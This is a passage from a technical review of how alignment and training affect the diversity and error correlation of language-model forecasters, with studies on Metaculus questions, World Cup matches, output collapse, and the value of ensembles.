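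*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) reports a more extreme loss of variety. Levy trained Qwen2.5 Instruct models on real outcomes and let them consult old versions of Wikipedia articles, and the models ended up predicting 50% for every question. Levy attributes this to the noise in single outcomes. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets keeping the division by the standard deviation. That choice weakens the result as evidence against outcome training in general.

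Levy had more success training the models to match Polymarket prices. Versions with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters started with different accuracy but ended with about the same. Levy attributes this to the short news summaries they all depended on. In one case, a summary wrongly reported that a ceasefire between Israel and Iran had been broken under the question's terms, and a trained model gave the event a 100% probability when the market gave it 0.6%. Equal scores don't prove that the models made the same forecasts, but training on prices gives every model the same target, and the better a model imitates the market, the less it can add to an ensemble that already includes the market price.

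The same training also works on models from different companies. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL* describes a public recipe that trains either Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B or Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on the same 1,024 questions with the same Brier reward. On later questions, Qwen3.8-27B's Brier score improved from 0.200 to 0.171 and GLM-5.3's from 0.205 to 0.153. Chandak and colleagues also improved Llama and Gemma models by training them on the questions they had made for Qwen3. Neither source reports whether the trained models' errors became more correlated, although comparing their forecasts before and after training would show this.

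Some training methods involve a second model, which is another possible source of shared mistakes. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), GLM-5.2 grades the forecasting model's work during training. Chandak and colleagues tried a first training stage in which their model imitated reasoning written by Grok-3-Mini.

Training a model to forecast may also make its forecasts less similar to those of other models. Mantic's forecast-trained gpt-oss-120b gives forecasts unlike those of most leading models, but Aitchison and colleagues did not test the version without this training, so the difference may have existed before it.

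## How similar the forecasts of aligned models are

Alignment and pretraining could each make models err together, but the cause matters only if the shared errors are large. Two studies measured how alike aligned models' forecasts are and found correlations of 0.77 on Metaculus questions and 0.94 on football matches. Both figures include agreement that any competent forecasters would show, so they don't establish that the models are nearly interchangeable.

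### Three models on 568 questions

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Theodor Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no Metaculus questions that resolved between 2019 and 2025. Each model saw the question and its background but no news, and had to reply with a number and no reasoning. Spiro subtracted the outcome from each forecast and correlated the errors.

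| | GPT-4o | Claude | Gemini | Metaculus community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, all 568 questions | 0.183 | 0.161 | 0.182 | 0.084 |
| Brier score, 414 questions without likely leaks | 0.242 | 0.212 | 0.248 | 0.100 |
| Average error (positive means too high) | +0.118 | +0.071 | +0.140 | not reported |

The correlation was 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini, an average of 0.77. All three models also leaned towards Yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points. The mean of the three forecasts would therefore be 11 points too high, which adds 0.012 to its Brier score.

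Spiro collected the forecasts in 2025, when the models' training data might already have included the outcomes of some questions. To check for this, Spiro flagged the 154 questions on which all three models gave the actual outcome a probability above 95%. Without these questions, the average correlation was 0.78, so they do not explain why the forecasts were similar. This check misses answers that had leaked to only one or two of the models, but such leaks should make the forecasts differ.

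Li and colleagues found a pattern that fits this among four Claude and two Qwen models. The correlation between the models' squared errors averaged 0.42 on questions resolved by the end of 2024 and 0.62 on those resolved from mid-2025, which fewer of the models could have seen. Even the later questions may have leaked, because three of the Claude models have training cutoffs after June 2025, according to the paper.

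### How much of the error is avoidable

Spiro calls the three models "a single oracle with noise". If that were the whole story, consulting a second model would add little, but the published figures imply large disagreements. Subtracting one model's error from another's removes the outcome and leaves the difference between their forecasts:

average of (p₁ − p₂)² = B₁ + B₂ − 2 × (ρσ₁σ₂ + b₁b₂)

B is a model's Brier score, b is its average error, σ is the standard deviation of its errors, and ρ is the correlation between the two models' errors. For GPT-4o and Claude, the mean squared difference between forecasts is 0.183 + 0.161 − 2 × 0.142 = 0.060. Its square root is about 0.25, so the two models' forecasts typically differed by about 25 percentage points, in a measure that gives large gaps more weight. Gemini's forecasts differed from each of theirs by about 29 points.

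These distances imply a diversity term of 0.026, so an equally weighted average of the three models would have scored about 0.150, compared with 0.175 for the typical model and 0.161 for the best one. Spiro did not score such an ensemble. The gain over the typical model is about six times what the AIA Forecaster got from averaging ten of its own runs, although on different questions.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* puts the effective number of forecasters at 1.3, while the standard formula gives 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.77) = 1.18. Both numbers make the ensemble seem almost pointless because they include error that no forecaster could have avoided.

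The community's score of 0.084 is a rough estimate of the unavoidable error. The average of very many models, each as accurate and as correlated as these three, would approach a score of 0.137, which is the error they share. If the community's error was all unavoidable, the typical model's avoidable error was 0.175 − 0.084 = 0.091, of which 0.137 − 0.084 = 0.053 was shared with the other models and 0.038 was its own. The correlation between the models' avoidable mistakes would then be 0.053 ÷ 0.091, or about 0.6. Even if those mistakes had been independent, the raw correlation would have been about 0.084 ÷ 0.175 = 0.48.

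The 0.6 estimate could be too high or too low. The community could read the news and the models could not, so part of the 0.053 may have been unavoidable for a model working from memory. But the estimate leaves out any avoidable mistakes that the community shared with the models.

### The comparison with people

Spiro concludes that the models' errors, with a correlation of 0.77, are three to five times as correlated as those of human forecasters. Spiro gives the typical human range as 0.1 to 0.3 and credits it to a 2014 paper by Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick. That range cannot be right for Metaculus forecasters if their errors are measured in the same way.

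The models' correlation of 0.77 is probably higher than that of the human forecasters, but not several times higher. Each of Spiro's questions had at least 20 human forecasters. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, the squared error of the average of 20 forecasts would be (1 + 19 × 0.3) ÷ 20, or 34%, of the average member's. The crowd scored 0.084, so its members would have to average 0.25, no better than always answering 50%. With a correlation of 0.1 they would have to average 0.58, and larger crowds would imply even worse scores. If the members averaged a more plausible 0.15, their correlation would be a little over 0.5. These figures are approximate because Metaculus uses a median that favours recent forecasts, not a mean.

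The human range also comes from a different kind of forecast. According to Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, the 2014 paper studied professional economists' predictions of quantities such as inflation and GDP, from a survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. In *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) estimated the error correlations in the same survey from 1968 to 2023 at 0.80 to 0.84 for growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation, depending on how far ahead the economists were forecasting. They attribute such correlations to overlapping information, and found that five to ten economists provide most of the benefit of averaging. Errors in a growth rate and in a probability are not directly comparable, but human experts' errors can evidently be highly correlated too.

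People who consult the models might also start to forecast more like them. Spiro examined 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The community's forecasts later moved towards the models', but no clear effect remained after Spiro allowed for both sets of forecasts moving towards the actual outcome. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size.

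### Seven models at the World Cup

*LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts before each of the 104 matches at the 2026 football World Cup, so that the results could not leak into them. It tested seven models from seven companies, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Each model gave probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win, with and without web search and under two prompts.

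When models forecast the same match under the same conditions, 24 hours before kickoff, the average correlation between two models' probabilities was 0.943, and the lowest for any pair was 0.903. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.0044, where zero means identical forecasts.

An equally weighted ensemble improved on the average member's Brier score by only 0.0047. This score adds up the squared errors for all three outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2, and the models' average scores ranged from 0.506 to 0.546. Schröder and colleagues point out that the gain equals the diversity term. A gain of this size implies that a typical model was about four percentage points from the ensemble on each outcome, and that two models were about six points apart.

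Skilled forecasters should not differ much on such matches, because football is too hard to predict to justify extreme probabilities and the forecasters mostly know the same things about the teams. In the most comparable condition, with web search and two hours before kickoff, bookmakers' final odds, which serve as a benchmark, scored 0.498, while the seven models averaged 0.511 and their ensemble scored 0.507. If no forecast could beat the odds, the average model's avoidable error was only 0.013. Seven models with independent mistakes of that size would have a diversity term of 0.011, compared with the 0.004 observed.

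By this estimate, the models disagreed a little over a third as much as they would have if their mistakes had been independent. Even full independence would have improved an ensemble only a little, because seven forecasters this close to the odds must also be close to one another. The estimate is fragile because the 95% confidence interval for the difference between Gemini and the odds is about 0.014 wide, which is more than the entire 0.013 at issue.

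Before the tournament, the models also picked the winner of each group. Seven models under four conditions made 28 picks for Group K, all of them Portugal, but Colombia won. Unanimous picks are weaker evidence of similarity than they seem, since a model that gives the favourite a 50% chance and one that gives it 90% will both pick it.

Two models differed by about six points here and by 25 to 29 points in Spiro's study. This does not show that newer models are more alike, because Spiro's questions covered many subjects and some had answers that one model may have memorized and another had not.

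### Which measure matters for an ensemble

Other studies use different measures, so the results cannot be ranked against one another. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) scores each answer as either right or wrong, and reports an average error correlation of 0.68 between runs of the same model. That is lower than the 0.77 between different companies' models in Spiro's study, even though runs of the same model should be more alike than models from different companies.

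| Measure | Reported figure | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation | 0.77 (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | The outcome that all forecasters share |
| Squared-error correlation | 0.62 on later questions (Li and colleagues) | The shared outcome |
| Correlation of right and wrong answers | 0.68 between runs of one model (*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*) | How hard the questions are |
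| Forecast correlation | 0.943 (Schröder and colleagues) | How much the true probabilities vary |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.0044 (Schröder and colleagues) | How close the forecasts are to 0% or 100% |

Li and colleagues interpret their figure as a sign that the leading models converge on the same hedged predictions. But any two models that gave every event a 30% chance would have a squared-error correlation of 1, whatever their reasons.

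Forecast correlation leaves out the outcome, but it can be high even when forecasts are far apart. Forecasts of 10%, 20% and 30% correlate perfectly with forecasts of 50%, 60% and 70%, even though they differ by 40 points on every question. For the World Cup, the forecasts of any model that distinguished strong teams from weak ones would correlate highly with those of the other models.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart two forecasts are, but it gives more weight to gaps near 0% and 100%. It is about 0.005 for forecasts of 50% and 60%, and about 0.026 for forecasts of 1% and 11%. For either pair, the averaged forecast has a Brier score 0.0025 lower, and so better, than the mean of the two individual scores.

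For the Brier score, the diversity term is the most useful of these measures because it equals how much better the ensemble scores than its members do on average. Even so, the World Cup ensemble scored better than four of the seven models and worse than three, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

Dissimilarity alone is also a poor guide to a model's value in an ensemble. In *TimeSeek* (2026), the correlation between each model's absolute errors and those of market prices ranged from 0.19 to 0.41. The model with the lowest correlation, Intellect-3, still did badly on questions where the market price was near 50%.

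### Why the similarity does not reveal its cause

All ten models in the two main studies had been aligned. Aitchison and colleagues also found that many leading models make highly correlated forecasts, but they too tested only post-trained models. These models should be similar whether the cause is alignment or shared pretraining, so their similarity can't tell us which it is.

Models might also make similar forecasts because they read the same sources, and web search provides limited evidence about this. Models with search mentioned betting odds far more often in their explanations, and their forecasts improved, but Schröder and colleagues found no detectable change in how similar the forecasts were. Models can therefore agree about football without reading the same sources, though shared sources could still matter on questions where the models know little beforehand.

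Spiro offers some evidence that the shared errors come from human writing. On technology questions, the models' forecasts were 25 points too high on average, and so were the community's forecasts on questions resolved before ChatGPT's launch. Across five subjects, the models' average errors correlated at 0.87 with the community's in that earlier period. Spiro concludes that the models inherited human biases from their training data, which would favour pretraining as the cause.

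However, only 16 of the earlier questions were about technology. If unusually few of those events happened, people and models would both look too optimistic, whatever the source of their beliefs. The correlation was −0.28 on questions resolved after the launch. Spiro compared the same set of model errors with both periods, and about three quarters of the questions came from the earlier one, so shared outcomes may explain much of the difference.

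To separate the effects of alignment from those of pretraining, a study would need to apply one of these measures to base models and their aligned versions on the same questions. It would also need to measure each model's accuracy, since accurate forecasters tend to make similar forecasts anyway.

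## What changes between a base model and its aligned version

Several studies compare models before and after alignment, though none uses probabilities of future world events. They measure how varied a model's answers are, how similar those answers are to other models' answers, or how well the model predicts people's decisions. Alignment usually reduces variety, and supervised fine-tuning often reduces it more than preference optimisation does. The effect of alignment on prediction depends on the task.

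### Ten answers to the same question

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) put 200 questions about popular misconceptions to the base and aligned versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. Each version answered each question ten times. A program then clustered answers that shared enough pairs of neighbouring letters. All ten answers fell into a single cluster on 1.0% of the questions for the base model and 28.5% for the aligned model. The average number of clusters per question fell from 9.26 for the base model to 3.58 for the aligned model.

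The size of this effect depends heavily on the length of the answers, which Liu cut off at 40 tokens. On 50 of the questions, the aligned model produced a single cluster 32% of the time with that limit, but only 8% of the time with a limit of 200 tokens. A forecasting bot that writes several paragraphs of reasoning is closer to the 200-token case. Differences in wording also don't reliably indicate differences in forecasts. Two runs may argue quite differently and both end at 35%, or use nearly the same words and end at 30% and 45%. Only the second pair adds to the diversity term.

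Other aligned models repeated themselves less. The single-cluster rate was 5.5% for Llama-3.2-3B and 1.0% for Mistral-7B. But when Liu grouped the same Mistral model's answers by meaning instead of letters, the rate was 33.5%, even at 200 tokens. That figure isn't comparable with the 0% for a base model that Liu contrasts it with, because the 0% comes from matching letters. The two programs that Liu used to group answers by meaning also barely agreed on which questions had varied answers, with a correlation of 0.033. This looks like a reason to distrust at least one of them, though Liu treats the results as independent confirmation because both programs found many single clusters.

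### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

The Allen Institute for AI publishes a copy of its Olmo 3 model after each stage of training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used the 7-billion-parameter versions to track the loss of variety from stage to stage. They drew 16 answers to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks, including mathematics, summaries and stories, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

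The Think version, which reasons before it answers, lost 62% of the base model's variety at supervised fine-tuning. Its training examples came from only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Preference optimisation removed another 4 points, and reinforcement learning on checkable results restored 4 points.

The Instruct version answers directly. Its fine-tuning started from the already narrowed Think model but used examples from more sources, which raised its variety from 38% to 62% of the base model's. Preference optimisation then lowered it by 23 percentage points. Both versions ended with a little over a third of the original variety, so the choice of training examples affected when variety was lost more than how much was lost.

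Karouzos and colleagues also switched off the Think model's reasoning. Its answers became less accurate but no more varied, so reasoning aloud does not cause the narrowing. Versions trained by reinforcement learning on checkable results, without supervised fine-tuning or preference optimisation, kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, so that kind of training seems to do little narrowing on its own. However, these versions were much less capable, solving 50–61% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 93% for the Think model.

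All the models ran at a temperature of 0.6. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and a setting of 1 leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. Olmo's developer recommends 1 for the base model, so the test may understate how much the base model's answers vary in ordinary use.

### How much of the lost variety was useful

Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the narrowing remained when they counted only correct answers. The share was less than 10% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, so training had mostly removed errors there. It was 57–64% on mathematics and 83% on a test of following precise instructions.

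A majority vote shows how much the remaining variety between runs can improve accuracy. On GSM8K, voting over 16 runs raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points, from 56% to about 80%, but raised the Think model's by only 0.4 points. Even with voting, the base model was less accurate than a single run of the Think model.

Comparing two models with the same accuracy gives a cleaner test. On a set of algebra problems, the Think model with its reasoning switched off and one of the versions trained only by reinforcement learning each scored about 49%. Voting across repeated samples added 7 points to the first model's score and 15 to the second's, and the second had twice as much variety among its correct answers. Switching off the reasoning handicaps the Think model artificially, so the comparison is suggestive at best, but it supports the idea that output collapse reduces the gain from repeated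 sampling.

Voting made every model less accurate on the misconception questions, where the most common answer was often the misconception. A forecasting ensemble that averages probabilities would keep some weight on the minority answer, unless alignment had already removed that answer.

### One hundred and five models name a tree

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) tested whether different models give the same answers by asking 105 models from more than twenty companies for one-word replies to 96 prompts. For "Name a tree", 95% of the answers were "oak". For 28 of the 96 prompts, one answer made up at least 80% of the total.

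Parikh scores each answer by its surprisal, which is −log₂ of the share of other models' answers that match it, with a small adjustment for answers that no other model gave. An answer that matches half of the others scores 1 bit, and one that matches an eighth scores 3 bits. A low average means a model answers like the rest.

Parikh then ran the same prompts on open models at each stage of training. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B averaged 5.88 bits. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the average to 2.44, which made the model's typical answer about eleven times as common among other models. Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning reduced it only slightly further, to 2.18 and then 2.15.

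Part of that first drop doesn't reflect convergence, because anything a base model writes instead of an answer counts as a very rare reply. To avoid this, Parikh compared the probabilities that each model gave to the most popular answers, about six per category. The base models already ranked the overall favourite first in 56–68% of the categories, against 17% by chance. In OLMo 3.1 32B, fine-tuning left that figure at 68% but increased the favourite's share of the probability among these answers from 44% to 58%. That increase amounts to only 0.4 bits on the favourite itself. The rest of the 3.4-bit drop must come from giving fewer rare answers and from learning to answer at all, two effects that Parikh's figures don't separate.

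Later training can also make a model less like the others. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same base model, but V3-0324 scores 1.61 bits and V3.2 scores 3.23, the third-highest of all 105 scores. They differ mostly because V3.2 spreads its answers more widely.

Any tree is a correct answer to "Name a tree", so agreement on "oak" does not reduce accuracy. The steeper rise in similarity that Goel and colleagues found among instruction-tuned models concerns wrong answers, which is more relevant to an ensemble. It also appeared on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. But they compared one group of base models with another group of tuned models, not each model with its own earlier version, so other differences between the groups could contribute to the result.

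### A preference that base models already have

*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) argues that alignment mostly reveals preferences that models acquire in pretraining. The authors fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about a thousand examples, 30 of which taught it to write metaphors in the form "X is a Y". None of the 30 concerned time, nostalgia, doubt, language or hope. When asked for metaphors on those topics, the tuned model still clearly favoured one metaphor for four of the five.

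The researchers next added one example on each topic to the training set. When the example used the model's favourite image, that image appeared in 48–92% of later answers. When it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in 1–12%. When it compared time to a sandwich or doubt to old sushi, the model did not pick up the image at all. Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it. Their follow-up weakens the second half of that claim, because the model learned an implausible image for time after five to seven copies of the example. Those copies made up less than 1% of the training set, and a real training set could easily repeat a stock phrase that often.

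Prompting alone also narrowed the base models' answers. When a prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help", as a chatbot might, Llama's base model compared time to a river in 87% of its answers. Olmo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs. All three models most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge, but each had a different most common comparison for nostalgia. A shared tendency from pretraining can therefore make models converge on some topics but not others. Qwen3's answers narrowed with the least prompting, possibly because its pretraining text already contained many chatbot-style answers. If so, some models released as base models may have lost part of their independence before alignment begins.

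*Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar pattern in tasks that ask for random outputs. The base models' answers varied with the wording of the prompt. After supervised fine-tuning, every wording produced roughly the same distribution of answers, one that the base model had already produced for some wordings. Preference optimisation then adjusted that distribution.

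The word "serendipity" fits this account less well. It was the most common reply when Parikh asked for any word, at 46% of the total. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B never gave it in 199 attempts. After supervised fine-tuning it was the model's top answer, at 14%, and the later stages reduced it to 7% and then 2%.

### Why the studies blame different stages

Liu attributes the collapse mainly to preference optimisation, Parikh to supervised fine-tuning, and Karouzos and colleagues to the choice of training data. Their figures conflict less than their conclusions. In the table, lower numbers mean less variety or more similarity to other models.

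| Measure | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimisation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters among ten answers (Liu) | Zephyr 7B | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 | no such stage |
| Clusters among ten answers (Liu) | Tülu 3 8B | 9.46 | 9.02 | not reported | 9.31 |
| Variety in meaning, % of base (Karouzos and colleagues) | Olmo 3 7B Think | 100 | 38 | 34 | 38 |
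| Variety in meaning, % of base (Karouzos and colleagues) | Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 100 | 62 | 39 | 34 |
| Distance from other models, bits (Parikh) | OLMo 3.1 32B | 5.88 | 2.44 | 2.18 | 2.15 |
| Distance from other models, bits (Parikh) | Tülu 3 8B | 8.69 | 5.62 | 5.75 | 5.92 |

Liu's case against preference optimisation rests on the single-cluster rate, which in Zephyr rose from 0% to 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and to 4.0% after preference optimisation. But the average number of clusters fell by about the same amount at each stage. The single-cluster rate counts only complete agreement, so it exaggerates the effect of whichever stage comes last. For example, if one stage raises the chance of a model's favourite answer from 30% to 60% and the next raises it to 90%, the chance that ten runs all give that answer goes from 0.0006% to 0.6% and then to 35%. Both stages raise the chance of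 the favourite answer by 30 percentage points, but nearly all of the increase in complete agreement comes after the second.

Fortier and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion partly because they start comparing training stages after supervised fine-tuning, when answers to most of their 100 open-ended prompts were already close in meaning. Their comparison shows that the later stages added little to this similarity, but it doesn't measure how much variety supervised fine-tuning had removed.

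Liu and Parikh both tested Tülu 3, and their results largely agree. Supervised fine-tuning made the answers less varied and more like other models' answers, and the later stages undid a little of this. The final model's number of clusters was not significantly different from the base model's. In most of these models, supervised fine-tuning therefore appears to reduce variety more than preference optimisation does, and preference optimisation appears to matter more when fine-tuning has left some variety to remove. None of the companies behind the strongest forecasting models publishes the intermediate versions needed to check whether this holds for those models.

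### From answers to probabilities

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why alignment might damage a model's probabilities as well as its variety. If a base model answers a question many times, the share of runs that give its most common answer should match how often answers with that share are right. This requires three conditions: training on the log loss, questions similar to the training text, and a model that can predict the distribution of its answers before it writes one. Supervised fine-tuning can satisfy all three, but reinforcement learning does not use the log loss, and long reasoning makes the distribution hard to predict. Forecasting bots usually reason at length, so a base model used in the same way would lose much of this advantage.

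In the exam tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, instruction tuning and the chat format together worsened the Brier score by 0.08, even though accuracy rose. Some damage of this kind is easy to reverse. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), a model looked badly calibrated after RLHF, but setting its temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on several tests. With two possible answers, that setting turns a probability of 98% into 83%. The correction worked because the model's probabilities were too extreme but still informative. More intensive training might do damage that no such adjustment can repair, according to the paper.

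Alignment may also change where a model's remaining variation comes from. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on reworded questions and found that wording accounted for a larger share of the variation in the chat model's answers. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, by contrast, the base models were the ones that responded to wording. Both findings can be true, because wording's share of the variation can rise while the total variation falls. If an aligned model gives nearly the same answer each time a question is worded the same way, most of the little variation left will come from changes in the wording.

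### Predicting the next move in a game

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) reports the largest comparison of matched pairs, in which 120 base models and their aligned versions predicted 10,050 human decisions in repeated games. In one game, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money. In another, a seller describes products whose quality the buyer can't check. Each model read the rules and the moves so far, and the researchers took its forecast from the token probabilities of the available choices, such as "accept" and "reject".

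The base model's forecasts correlated more strongly with the players' actual decisions than the aligned model's did in 213 of 235 comparisons. This advantage disappeared when the players had no shared history.

| Decisions | Base model ahead | Aligned model ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Negotiation, first round | 33 | 39 |
| Negotiation, later rounds | 56 | 1 |
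| Persuasion, first round | 23 | 30 |
| Persuasion, later rounds | 31 | 8 |
| Two-choice games, played repeatedly | 81 | 13 |
| Two-choice games, played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The prompt format does not explain the base models' lead in repeated games. They were ahead five to one when both versions received plain text, and by slightly more when both received the aligned model's chat format. The selection of pairs is a larger concern, because only 235 of the 480 possible comparisons (120 pairs in four kinds of repeated game) passed the researchers' filters. The base models also led under stricter and looser filters. The reported p-value, below 10⁻⁴⁰, assumes that the comparisons are independent, but 97 of them involve Qwen models that probably share much of their training.

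Shapira and colleagues attribute the pattern to raters' approval of fair and cooperative behaviour, which teaches an aligned model to predict what people ought to do. This may help in games played once, where the aligned models' forecasts were closer to the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no player would gain by switching alone. People's actual choices in those games had a correlation of 0.62 with the equilibrium. After several rounds, people retaliate and hold grudges, which the aligned models predict less well.

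Another possibility is that base models are better at continuing a pattern. Pretraining consists of continuing documents, and from the second round on, the prompt contains the player's own earlier moves. If the cause is instead an idealised view of people, base models might be better at forecasting whether a union will accept a pay offer or a government will keep to a ceasefire. If it is pattern continuation, they would help mainly when the prompt includes a long record of similar decisions, which a typical forecasting question lacks.

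The method also favours base models in a way a forecasting tournament would not. The models had to answer immediately, while an aligned forecasting model normally searches and reasons first. And because the researchers measured how well forecasts correlated with outcomes, overconfidence could explain some of the aligned models' deficit. Pushing forecasts towards 0% and 100% can lower the correlation even if their order stays the same, and an ensemble could correct some of that overconfidence.

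The reversal between the first and later rounds suggests that base and aligned models make different mistakes, which is a reason to combine them. Shapira and colleagues did not test a combination.

### Twenty-six million human responses

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They used Psych-201, a collection of almost 26 million responses by 208,021 people in psychological experiments, and computed each model's log score on those responses. Base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families scored better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison.

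The differences were small. Instruction tuning worsened the score by 0.11 standard deviations on average, and training for reasoning worsened it by 0.14. But the gap for instruction tuning widened from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models improved. If that trend continues, tests on old models will understate alignment's effect on new ones.

Overconfidence does not fully explain this result. If post-training had only made the models overconfident, they would still have picked the most likely response as often as before, but they picked it less often. Their answers therefore seem to be missing some information about human behaviour, which recalibration could not restore.

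These results seem to conflict with the aligned models' success on lotteries and one-off games, but the studies differ in their data and scoring. Each transcript in Psych-201 covers a whole experimental session, so a model usually sees a participant's earlier responses, as it does in the later rounds of a game. Shapira and colleagues compared forecasts of one-off choices with the share of people who made each choice, while Binz and colleagues scored the prediction of each individual response.

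Binz and colleagues suggest that base models reproduce people's biases, and that training for reasoning replaces those biases with correct answers. If so, a base model would be better than the trained model at predicting human behaviour, such as how voters will react to a scandal. It might be worse at predicting events that don't depend on human behaviour, such as a hurricane, because copying people's misjudgements would only add error.

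Post-training does not necessarily cause this damage. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on an earlier, smaller collection of the same kind of experiments, was better at predicting responses in new tasks by 0.28 standard deviations.

### Changing a forecast after the news

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) compares "base" models with further-trained ones on forecasting questions. The researchers matched Metaculus questions with news items to make 1,613 pairs. Each model gave a probability before and after reading the news, and the researchers checked whether its forecast moved in the same direction as the Metaculus crowd's.

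Models trained to reason did better. The reasoning version of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model moved with the crowd 35% of the time, compared with 26% for the base version. The figures were 34% and 22% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and 25% and 24% for the smallest Qwen model.

All these rates are low, partly because the models rated each event from 1 to 10. They could not express a change from 60% to 63%, while any movement by the crowd counted as a change. The models were also scored against the crowd's opinion rather than the outcome, so a model that ignored a misleading article would score lower if the crowd had believed it, even though its independence would be valuable in an ensemble.

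The comparison cannot show what alignment does because the "base" models are, according to a footnote, instruction models. Both models in each pair had been post-trained, so the study measures the benefit of reasoning training over ordinary instruction tuning. True base versions of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 are publicly available, and someone could add them to the same test, with the actual outcomes as the target.

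## What ensembles of language models gain

Averaging forecasts from aligned language models improves accuracy, so some useful differences between models, or between runs of the same model, must have survived alignment. The published tests can't measure how much difference alignment removed, because none of them appears to include a base model.

### Twelve models and 925 people

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of an ensemble of twelve language models. The models ranged from GPT-4 and Claude 2 to open models with 7 billion parameters, and three could search the internet. The researchers asked each model 31 yes-or-no questions, three times each, during a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024. For each question, they took the median of all the answers as the ensemble's forecast and compared it with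 the median forecast of the tournament's 925 human entrants, who could choose which questions to answer.

The ensemble had a Brier score of 0.20 and the human crowd 0.19 (lower is better), a difference far from significant (p = 0.85). But the test had little power. The spread of the scores implies a standard error of about 0.04 for the difference, so either group would have had to beat the other by about 0.08 for the difference to be significant. The researchers also ran an equivalence test, which supports only the conclusion that their scores differ by less than 0.081. That margin is wide, given that the ensemble scored only 0.05 better than a constant forecast of 50%.

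The individual models' scores averaged 0.23, ranging from 0.15 for GPT-4 to 0.38 for Cohere's Coral. The ensemble therefore did better than the average model but worse than GPT-4 alone. GPT-4's lead may be partly luck, because the only significant differences between models involved Coral. GPT-4 was also not an obvious choice beforehand, because in an earlier tournament its forecasts were not significantly better than assigning 50% to every question.

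Taking the median of the models' forecasts improved overall calibration but did not remove their shared lean towards Yes. The ensemble scored 0.041 on a calibration measure based on squared gaps, where lower is better, compared with an average of 0.085 for the individual models. Only one model did better than the ensemble. The models' forecasts averaged 57%, but only 14 of the 31 events (45%) happened. A lean of 12 points adds about 0.015 to a Brier score.

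### Ten runs of one model

Alur and colleagues built the AIA Forecaster around repeated sampling. Its ten agents normally all run OpenAI's o3, and each chooses its next search based on what it has already found. A supervisor agent then reads their reasoning, looks for disagreements, and searches for facts that could settle them. The system uses the supervisor's revised forecast if the supervisor has high confidence in it, and otherwise uses the mean of the ten agents' forecasts. A final step corrects the result for hedging.

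A simple formula shows how much further runs should help. If the runs are independent, the expected score for the mean of N runs is

score = limit + V ÷ N

V is the variance between runs, and the limit is the score that the mean of the runs would approach as the number of runs grows. The AIA Forecaster scored 0.1182 with one run and 0.1140 with the mean of ten, which gives V = 0.0047 and a limit of 0.1135.

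*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a newer system, GPT-5.1 with search, on 1,587 ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026. One run scored 0.1517, and an ensemble of ten runs scored 0.1417 (6.6% lower). If that ensemble was a plain mean, the same calculation gives a V of 0.0111 and a limit of 0.1406.

| Runs averaged | AIA Forecaster | GPT-5.1 with search |
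|---|---|---|
| 1 (measured) | 0.1182 | 0.1517 |
| 5 (calculated) | 0.1145 | 0.1428 |
| 10 (measured) | 0.1140 | 0.1417 |
| Unlimited (calculated) | 0.1135 | 0.1406 |

Most of the benefit should therefore come from the first five runs. Alur and colleagues found that the score on their prediction-market questions improved sharply up to five runs and only a little from five to fifteen.

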